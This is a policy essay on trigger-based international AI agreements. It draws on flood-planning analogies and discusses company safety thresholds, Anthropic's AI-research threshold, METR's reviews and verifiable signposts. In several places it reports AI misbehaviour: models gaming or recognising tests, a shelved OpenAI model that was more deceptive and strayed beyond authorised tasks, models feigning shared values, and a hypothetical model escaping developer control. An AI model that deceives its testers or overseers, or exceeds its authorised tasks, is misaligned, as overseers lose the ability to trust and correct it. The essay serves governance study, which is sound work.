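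Training compute grows fairly steadily, but particular abilities may not. Kolt and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems to resist AI for at least several years, but OpenAI's o3 model soon solved over 25% of them. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). With jumps like these, a model could pass both the trigger and the tipping point between two rounds of tests, leaving no lead time.

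Flood planners also largely agree on what they are measuring, though they have technical disputes. When the Environment Agency recalculated the starting levels from which it measures future tides, the new figures pointed to an earlier deadline upstream of the barrier and possibly a later one downstream. But everyone could consult the same tide gauges, and the Met Office, Britain's weather service, reviewed the findings on water levels and river flows. AI has no comparable shared measure of danger. Kolt and colleagues examined AI frameworks from the United States, China and the European Union and found that all could change, but none specified what information would prompt a change.

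They do not think this is necessarily a defect, since detailed rules cannot anticipate every contingency and an open-ended standard leaves regulators room for judgment. That seems reasonable within one country, but it is riskier among rival states, because each would have to trust the others' judgment about when the standard applied. Reuel and Undheim (2024) would have preferred more precision. In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, they criticized the EU's AI Act for presuming that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk without stating what would prompt a revision of that figure. They were wrong that nobody could update it, since the European Commission can, but the timing is still left to the Commission's judgment.

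AI companies can also change their behavior in response to being measured, which the sea can't do. Even in London, officials can influence an indicator. The Environment Agency plans to stop closing the barrier for smaller river floods by 2035, which will reduce the number of closures and help keep it within the limit. This is legitimate because closures wear the barrier out, but parts of west London will face a higher risk of flooding unless the agency and residents find other protection. An AI company has more ways to influence an indicator and more to gain from doing so. Reuel and Undheim expected developers to respond to a compute threshold by splitting a model into several products, each trained to just below it. They also noted that most of the expertise lies with the companies, so regulators depend on the firms they are trying to regulate for their measurements.

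Finally, flood planners usually answer to a government that can compel people to act or pay for the work itself. This authority can be patchy, as the Thames shows, but a treaty would have even less. A town that raises its sea wall is safer whether or not a town on another coast does the same, but a state that restrains its AI developers bears the burden and may gain little safety if a rival's developers carry on. It therefore needs to know that other states will act on the same trigger, which flood planners rarely have to worry about.

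### Could faster feedback make up for this?

Reuel and Undheim are more hopeful. They argue that adaptive governance can keep pace with AI because it has feedback built in, so policymakers can see which rules are failing and revise them quickly. This argument has some merit. A flood planner who needs 60 yearly readings has to wait 60 years, whereas testers can run a model through 60 trials in a short time and repeat them with each new release. States could discover within months that a test was useless, while the Thames planners took nine years to complete their first full monitoring review.

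The advantage is greatest for questions that a controlled test can answer, such as whether a model can break into a particular kind of computer system. More trials make the score more precise, but they can't show that the test measures the right thing, and a model that recognizes the test may give misleading results every time. Data on severe accidents, by contrast, accumulate only as the accidents happen. If states set a trigger of three serious incidents in a given period, they would face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed warnings as the town counting floods, and even one incident might be intolerable.

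Kolt and colleagues also warn that waiting to learn more can leave it too late to act effectively. Closing borders works best at the start of a pandemic, when officials know least about the disease, and is much less useful once the infection has spread. They think some AI risks may follow the same pattern, which would favor acting on weaker evidence than a flood engineer would accept.

Learning faster also doesn't make governments act faster. The Environment Agency learned from a model, without waiting for another decade of tides, that London's upstream walls would be too low by 2050, but it still has to settle who will raise them and how to fund the work. An AI agreement could benefit from monthly tests only if states had settled responsibility and funding before the trigger fired.

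## What would a trigger-based AI agreement contain?

Most proposals for trigger-based AI rules are only outlines, and the most detailed treaty draft makes little use of triggers. Four proposals show the range.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the if-then commitment, described it in the Carnegie Endowment primer. A few months later, his *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) suggested which abilities should activate such commitments. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would oblige states to pause the development of models that government testers found too risky. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argued for a pact under which both countries would slow down when agreed warning signs appeared.

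*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would probably kill everyone. The draft treaty's main limits would apply at once, which makes it a useful contrast to a trigger-based agreement.

| Proposal | Trigger | Determining body | Obligation | Release condition |
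|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | A model has, or is near, a named dangerous ability | The developer or a regulator | Provide set safeguards, or don't release or store the model | The safeguards are in place |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Training compute passes a threshold, then testers find an unacceptable risk | AI safety institutes | Audits above the threshold, then a pause | None given |
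| Wagman | Warning signs show danger approaching faster than safeguards | Not part of her formula | Slow or pause specified development steps | Not part of her formula |
| *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | None for the main limits; worrying signs in a monitored run for a pause | A new international agency | Ban on large training runs; pause of smaller ones on order | Agency deems a paused run safe; the main limits have no end date |

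### What sets off the obligation

Karnofsky wanted each tripwire to describe an AI ability that could do great harm, might appear fairly soon and would be hard to make safe. If a risk is easy to remove, developers may as well remove it now instead of waiting for a trigger. By great harm, Karnofsky meant a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion, even after people had responded to the first signs of trouble. AI-assisted fraud might not qualify, because banks would improve their defenses after early incidents.

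Two of the six provisional tripwires concern chemical and biological weapons, and two concern hacking. The other two are a dramatic fall in the cost of professional persuasion and the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. Karnofsky paired tripwires with "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could realistically run within about a year. For a weapons tripwire, the model might have to coach an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless outside the test, but developers would have no practical way to find out, so Karnofsky thought they should arguably act as if the danger were real. This rule would help in a treaty, because a government that disliked a result could otherwise keep asking for more tests.

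Scholefield and colleagues combine a simple trigger with one that needs judgment. Once a developer exceeds a set amount of training compute, AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, examine the model at intervals during its development. If they find an unacceptable risk, states must ensure that work on the model pauses. The institutes would also set and revise the compute threshold. Earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed put it between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. One of these, by Tolga Bilge, is a short escalation ladder in which only a joint international laboratory could develop a model above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could develop one above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

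Wagman proposes that the United States and China monitor how fast AI is approaching dangerous abilities. Possible warning signs include rapid growth in the share of AI research done by AI alone, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests, and unusual jumps in computing power. Developers would slow down when a dangerous ability was approaching faster than safeguards could be prepared. This resembles the flood planners' rule about lead time. If an ability looks 12 months away and the safeguards need 18, developers should already have slowed down. However, nobody has a reliable estimate of how far away such abilities are or how long the safeguards would take.

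Under the draft treaty, states would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP without waiting for any such sign. They would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance. The drafters would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the cap slightly below the compute used to train some models near the state of the art in August 2025, to allow for more efficient training methods.

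The drafters also considered smaller first steps that would keep open the option of shutting down AI research later. They advised against them because they thought the situation was already out of hand and might not become much clearer before it was too late. This is a serious objection to triggers in general, since a trigger is useful only if a recognizable warning comes before the danger. But acting at once requires political will that does not yet exist, as Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) acknowledged in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which sets out a later version of the plan. A conditional agreement would require less of states at the start, though rival states might still refuse it.

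### Amodei's waiting period

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a much simpler trigger. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined principles for American legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. A company that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei wanted to prevent the extreme case, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He said AI could not do this yet but might be able to in the near future.

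Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day version. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that staff may still use a new model for safety and security work during that time, and that Amodei calls the company's measures experiments, not permanent commitments. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), linked the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 to investor pressure to keep releasing models.

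The proposed rule would govern companies under American law, and each new frontier model would trigger it. Amodei treats coordination with China as a separate step. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Governments could still copy the rule into a treaty. It is attractive because nobody has to prove that a model is dangerous before the wait begins, and everyone knows when the wait will end unless the agency extends it. But someone would have to decide which models count as significantly more capable, and the wait could end before anyone has shown that the model is safe to use.

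Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks 14 days is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models would come between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point at which Anthropic could no longer stop it. If no progress took place during the six 14-day waits, they would add 84 days. He considers both assumptions generous. Amodei would adopt the longer wait only if competitors did the same. Häggström objects to this condition because he thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally.

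On Häggström's arithmetic, a wait of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days of delay, but the actual delay would probably be much shorter. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a computer model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During each wait, a company would continue its research with its previous model, which would be only slightly worse than the new one.

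The AI Futures Project obtained results of a similar size, which Lifland (2026) gives for two milestones in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

These figures are medians of very wide distributions. Because both analyses rely on the same group's modeling, their agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right. But Amodei himself argued, in an earlier essay that Gould and Bostock quote, that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Neither version of the wait comes close to that long in these estimates.

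Amodei said in his announcement that Anthropic might increase the number of days, and that even a limited delay is enough to prevent a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. Lifland, who wants a longer wait, also thought the 14 days would be useful practice. That seems a reasonable defense of the 14 days as a trial, but it doesn't address Häggström's complaint about how little time they would provide.

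### Who decides

Karnofsky's paper on tripwires deliberately leaves out enforcement, transparency and accountability. Because the primer allows for voluntary commitments, the body that decides whether a trigger has been met could be the company that wants to sell the model. How companies have applied their own safety policies is therefore relevant to any treaty with the same structure.

Scholefield and colleagues name AI safety institutes but don't settle which country's institute would judge a contested model. They note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. Other governments would then have to accept its results. In effect, the American and Chinese institutes would each judge their own country's models. When they wrote, China had no single official institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organizations that together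 did similar work.

Their treaty is also ambiguous about the burden of proof. The institutes should be "convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but states must ensure a pause only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable. If tests are inconclusive, work on the model stops if developers have to prove safety but continues if the institutes have to prove danger. The ambiguity would matter often, because the British institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe.

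In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Downes (2026) dismissed this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That may be too harsh, but a company could call almost any safeguards sufficient if nobody else had the authority to overrule it.

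The draft treaty is the most specific about authority. The head of its international agency could tighten a compute threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a 15-member council approved it by majority vote. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold five of the seats, but without their usual veto. The *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligence, describes the later version, in which the council begins with only the United States and China and decides unanimously. The two powers would probably find unanimity easier to accept, but either could then block a decision.

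Better procedures won't remove the need for judgment. Amodei wants governments to be able to block unacceptably risky models through a well-defined process that isn't arbitrary or secretive. Lifland supports giving governments this authority but doubts that anyone can avoid contested decisions, given how little is known about assessing these risks. The AI Futures Project would prefer a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors could then measure computing use without having to agree on how dangerous a particular model was.

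### What ends a pause

Negotiators would also have to decide how a pause ends. Scholefield and colleagues give no condition for resuming work. Under the draft treaty, the agency can pause a run if monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behavior, and the pause lasts "until they deem it safe". That wording doesn't specify what evidence they would need. Karnofsky's condition is clearer in principle, since a developer may proceed once it has the required safeguards, but someone still has to judge whether those safeguards work.

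*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) gives an absence of AI-related incidents as one possible condition for ending a halt on training. This would be weak evidence for ending it. A halt would keep new models from causing incidents, so a year without incidents might show only that the halt was working.

A time limit is easier to apply. The same paper discusses START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which was to last 15 years, with an option for the parties to extend it by five. For an AI pause, the important choice is what happens if the parties can't agree on whether to extend it. Either side can prolong the pause indefinitely if both must vote to end it. If both must vote to renew it, a government that wants to resume only has to wait for the pause to expire. Those who fear an irreversible catastrophe will prefer the pause to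 continue by default, but governments will probably find it easier to sign an agreement under which it expires.

A pause might also end because of what a rival does. Lifland proposes that the United States quickly pause AI research and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind. The condition for ending the pause would then depend on American officials' judgment of Chinese intentions, and such a condition would be hard to write into a treaty with China.

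### An illustrative ladder

The escalation ladder below illustrates how the parts fit together, and its figures are invented. It involves two states and addresses one danger, that AI could take over the work of building better AI. A joint panel has three members from each state and a chair whom both accept. The states share the panel's costs equally, and developers pay for equipment in their own data centers.

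| | Step 1: Notify | Step 2: Test | Step 3: Secure and wait | Step 4: Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signpost | Planned training compute | Success on day-long AI research tasks | Success on month-long AI research projects | Ability to build a better model |
| Trigger | A developer plans a run above 10²⁶ FLOP | A notified model completes half the tasks | A model completes half the projects without help | A model builds a small successor, better than others of its size, without help |
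| Determining body | National regulator | National testers; the other state can demand a repeat | Joint panel; a reported result stands unless five of seven members reject it within 21 days | Joint panel; the same rule, within 7 days |
| Obligation | Report the run and register its data center | Admit joint testers, fit monitoring equipment and keep the weights unpublished | Guard the weights and don't use the model to improve successors | Both states stop all training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP |
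| Lead time | 14 days | 30 days to begin | 14 days | 3 days |
| Release condition | The developer cancels the run or retires the model | The model fails the month-long projects in two rounds of tests | 90 days have passed and five panel members find the security adequate | Five panel members accept evidence that training can resume safely, or 12 months pass and the states don't both renew |

Drawn as a pathway, the ladder shows what each step contributes to the halt.

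```
 STEP 1          STEP 2          STEP 3              STEP 4
 Notify -------> Test ---------> Secure and wait --> Halt
   |               |               |                   ^
   |               |               +-- guarded sites --+
   |               |                                   |
   |               +-- trained testers, monitors ------+
   |                                                   |
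   +-- register of large data centers -----------------+
```

To verify a halt, each state needs the locations of the other's large data centers, a way to tell whether the chips there are training a model, and people who can interpret the readings. Building all this from nothing would be slow. The draft treaty allows 120 days just to locate, list and consolidate clusters with the capacity of more than 16 leading AI chips. If states began this work only when the last trigger fired, and fitting the monitoring equipment took a year, the largest training runs could be four times as big before either side could confirm that the other had stopped, assuming training compute kept growing fourfold a year.

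In the ladder, this work starts at step 2, but the three-day lead time is realistic only if the triggers fire far enough apart. A verified halt can begin at whichever of these comes later:

- three days after the trigger for step 4 fires; or
- 12 months after work on the monitoring equipment begins.

If step 4 is triggered five months after that work begins, the states must wait another seven months or halt without being able to check on each other. This could easily happen, because AI abilities can jump between tests. It would be safer to begin fitting the equipment when the treaty enters into force, just as the Dutch planners would protect space for the highest lake level decades before they might need it. The parties would then pay for equipment they might never use.

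Step 2's ban on publishing weights also keeps step 3 possible, since neither state could guard weights that were already public. A very capable model might meet the trigger for step 4 before anyone had applied the earlier steps to it, so the treaty should specify that each trigger also activates all earlier obligations.

Once testers report that a model has met the trigger for step 3 or 4, the obligation begins unless five members of the panel reject the finding, so a state's three members cannot block it on their own. But a state that was behind in AI might report doubtful results to stop its rival, because it would lose less from a halt, and its three members could then keep the panel from rejecting those results. Requiring five votes to confirm a result would prevent this, but would let either state block a justified halt. A state's three members could also refuse to let training resume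 under step 4, which is why the halt expires after a year unless both states renew it. If the danger remained after that year and only one state wanted to continue the halt, it could not use this treaty to hold the other to it.

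## How have AI companies' own triggers performed?

The record of the triggers AI companies have set for themselves is the closest thing to a trial of AI triggers. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable without safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chooses its own thresholds and decides for itself whether it has reached them.

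### What the policies require

| Company | Capability threshold | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weapons: a model could significantly help people with basic technical training. AI research: AI doubles the pace of progress | Weapons: safeguards against misuse and theft. AI research: closer monitoring, security work and risk reports |
| OpenAI | High: a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Critical: it could open unprecedented ones | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well |
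| Google DeepMind | Critical capability level: a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company mitigates it | A response plan, stronger protection of the weights, and a review of the safety case before release |

OpenAI's definitions come from the April 2025 version of its policy, which counts thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as severe harm. Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold below each critical level. The flood planners would call the critical level the tipping point and the alert threshold the trigger.

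Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits all three companies with clear internal triggers and named decision-makers. He criticizes the triggers because each covers one kind of hazard within one company. For example, a model that escaped its developer's control but could not improve itself might not set off any of them.

### Biological weapons in 2025

Anthropic first applied its stricter safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), when it released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. In one test, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who could use the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 met the threshold for these safeguards, but could no longer rule that out. It added filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological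 and nuclear weapons, and limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the model's weights.

OpenAI followed on July 17, classifying ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the required safeguards as a precaution. In August, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its alert threshold for similar weapons.

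All three companies acted on suspicion, which is how a trigger should work when tests are weak. But the response was fairly easy for them, because they had already developed the safeguards and could release their models with them in place. Like the Environment Agency's repairs on the Thames, these responses needed no outside funding.

### The AI research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a harder test, because the obvious response would be to slow the research down. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that under the company's policy the threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, so that one year brings as much as two years would have before.

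For the second, Anthropic compares the current pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The threshold also applies before the doubling happens if Anthropic expects it.

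Doubling progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out roughly how much more. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods. If larger runs normally contribute a share *c* of progress and keep growing at the same rate, methods must improve faster by a factor of

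(2 − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

This factor is 2.5 if *c* is a third and 3 if *c* is a half, which matches Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3. Improving methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor speeds up, labor must speed up by the square of that factor. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty, which means labor would speed up four to nine times. AI may therefore have already transformed the laboratory's work by the time this trigger fires.

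METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has checked Anthropic's assessments of this risk several times. In February 2026 Anthropic reported a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion, but only because other evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it. It found the evidence Anthropic presented inadequate. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

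Anthropic acknowledged in its public August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but said the pace had not yet doubled. METR also read a private version, which was less certain. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two and called a higher figure plausible, although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

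In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July 15. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026).

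METR published that review on November 5 together with a broader study, for which Anthropic gave it internal data and staff interviews over about 11 weeks. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though Brinsa reports that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Scores on a combined index of many benchmarks rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

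METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October. But Chan and Huamani note that the estimate may be too high, because the speed-up might be limited to tasks that a computer can grade, and Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress.

The range is so wide that whether a threshold of two has been met depends on who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues' treaty also leaves unclear who bears it. The measurements may not improve soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the relevant abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

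Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers accelerate. METR could tell readers where a redaction affected its conclusions, but readers still had to trust its judgment. Governments would probably face the same difficulty with each other, since evidence that one country's developers are speeding up may show a rival how to do the same.

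### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its prospectus went through three versions in 15 days. In the first, on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact. On November 2, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the investigation, argued on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed it.

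On November 10, Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Zinner reports that it declared the threshold met "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the declaration was based on the expected direction of research, not on that model alone.

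Acting on a forecast makes sense here, as it did for London's river walls, because the research is already finished by the time benchmark scores show faster progress. If the July models did cross the threshold, Anthropic recognized it almost four months late. At twice the former pace, that is nearly eight months of ordinary progress. But the filing didn't specify which future models Anthropic meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. In a treaty, a government could use such vague forecasts to declare a trigger met, or not met, whenever that suited it.

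Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The news may have appeared in the prospectus because a company that misleads investors there risks being sued. If so, legal liability did more than the safety policy to make the determination public.

### What followed

The threshold did not require Anthropic to pause. Under its policy, the company plans to record critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and for worrying behavior by employees or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic assessments of whether its models behave as intended, and risk reports with outside review. It plans internal testing that finds ways around its safeguards more effectively than its bug bounty participants do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed a version of this testing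 for biological and chemical weapons on October 6, a month before the determination, which is a small example of preparation shortening the lead time.

These measures address part of the danger. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, so there was still human work to observe. But more monitoring doesn't slow the acceleration that set off the trigger. Anthropic's policy contains more demanding steps, but the company recommends them for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to taking them alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points to a commercial reason for this. On his reading of the first filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

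Amodei presented Anthropic's new measures, including the 14-day wait it adopted in November, as voluntary first steps toward the legislation he was proposing.

Outside checks became stronger during the year. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted METR's October review of another part of the August report, although *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says it made no redactions. For the November assessment, METR had sole control of its conclusions and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the company also committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. But Anthropic still decided whether it had met the threshold.

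### A release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's tests had a more visible effect in September 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

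This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a planned product because of a test. It is weaker evidence that companies will act on capability thresholds, since the problem was how the model behaved, not how much it could do. A treaty might therefore need triggers for both behavior and capability. OpenAI's loss was also limited, because it could continue developing other models, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A government asked to halt all large training runs would give up much more.

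### Learning or weakening?

Companies have often revised their policies, sometimes shortly before a threshold mattered. Most of the changes below can be read in two ways.

| Change | As learning | As weakening |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025: OpenAI stops tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk | Other rules suit the problem better | A whole class of danger loses its trigger |
| May 2025: Anthropic excludes some theft by insiders from its ASL-3 security standard | The original standard was broader than the threat required | The change came about a week before Anthropic applied the standard |
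| September 2025: Google DeepMind adds a critical level for harmful manipulation | The policy covers a newly recognized danger | None; the change adds a trigger |
| February 2026: Anthropic drops its promise to pause if its safeguards fall behind | A lone pause would let less careful rivals set the pace | The strongest obligation disappears as models become more dangerous |
| By August 2026: Anthropic updates its thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons | Better definitions reflect experience | The company rewrites a test that it may soon meet |

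The last row comes from the list of policy changes in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The company's research threshold had already changed considerably. In late 2024, one way to meet it was for a model to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The equivalent test now requires a model that could replace the whole research staff. There is a case for the change, because a model might do a junior employee's tasks without greatly accelerating research. On its own, the new test would be met much later, but the separate test for doubled progress partly offsets the delay.

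Mengesha gives reasons to expect some weakening. Precise triggers limit managers' freedom to respond to competitors, and false alarms create pressure to relax the rules. He also notes that Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without such safeguards. He calls this conditional rule transparent but says it relaxes commitments.

A useful test is whether a company would have made the same change if the threshold had still been far away. Google DeepMind probably would have. Anthropic's change to its insider rule is harder to defend on this test because of its timing. The abandoned pause is more complicated. The company mainly argued that stopping alone might not make the world safer, which is true of many unilateral commitments. That argument would not apply under a treaty that bound its rivals, so the episode is clearer evidence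 of the weakness of acting alone than of any weakness in triggers.

Mengesha proposes that companies file their if-then plans with a public authority in a standard, time-stamped form. They could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met. Companies could presumably still revise their plans, but outsiders would see what had changed and when.

### Would older thresholds already have fired?

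Some people argue that developers should also act on triggers they never adopted. They say that in 2020, a rule to pause AI development if a model behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' values would have seemed reasonable. Researchers have since seen models do both, and proponents of this view think people have merely grown used to behavior that would once have alarmed them. They want developers to pause now, until safety researchers agree on the safeguards and companies put them in place. They would count borderline cases too, because they think precautions should begin when a system looks potentially dangerous.

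Standards can drift, as the revisions above show. But an imagined rule is a poor way to measure the drift, because its writer already knows what models have done and can choose conditions they have met while leaving out those they haven't. "Deceptive behavior" could also mean anything from a weak model misleading its testers in a contrived experiment to a powerful one sabotaging its developer. A real rule would have had to distinguish between these cases and specify what safeguards would end the pause.

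Thresholds that people wrote down provide a fairer test. Companies treated the biology thresholds as met in 2025, at least as a precaution, and responded as they had promised. Karnofsky's 2024 tripwires included the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic's determination suggests that models are close to having this ability, if they don't have it already. Karnofsky's rule against releasing or storing such a model without adequate safeguards is stricter than Anthropic's policy. Older thresholds therefore give some support for stricter action now, but more for requiring particular safeguards than for a general pause.

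A treaty could make this comparison routine. Whenever the parties revised a threshold, the determining body could test new models against both the old and new wording for two years and publish both results. If a model met only the old threshold, the governments that had changed it would have to explain why a danger they had once identified no longer required a response.

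## Which AI indicators could rival states verify together?

Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR's estimate of how much the company's research had sped up ranged from almost not at all to nearly threefold. Rival governments would start with much less data, and each would have to accept a measurement made on the other's territory, often inside a private company, that might oblige it to stop valuable work. Their choice of signpost therefore depends on who can measure it as well as how closely it tracks the danger.

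### Five tests for a signpost

A signpost for an agreement between rivals should pass five tests:

- **It tracks the danger.** The reading rises when the risk rises, and not otherwise.
- **It gives early warning.** The reading changes at least one lead time before the harm.
- **Both sides can measure it.** Each state can take the reading itself or check the other's.
- **It resists manipulation.** Nobody can cheaply change the reading without changing the danger.
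- **It reveals few secrets.** Measuring it doesn't hand a rival model weights, training methods or knowledge of weapons.

Both sides must be able to measure a signpost, but each also needs to protect its secrets. Access that reassures one state may show it where the other is vulnerable. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this conflict to explain why arms control is so rare. Daley (2026), who draws on their work in *Proving the Negative*, thinks AI makes the problem worse, because software that finds more violations in a set of records can also infer more secrets from them.

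The scores below are rough judgments, and the rest of this section gives the reasons for them.

| Signpost | Tracks the danger | Early warning | Both can measure | Resists manipulation | Few secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Chip stocks and data center power | Poor | Good | Good for large sites | Fair | Good |
| Capability test results | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor |
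| Speed-up of AI research by AI | Good | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Incidents | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair |

No candidate does well throughout. States can most easily check the physical signposts, but these are only loosely related to danger.

### Compute thresholds in law

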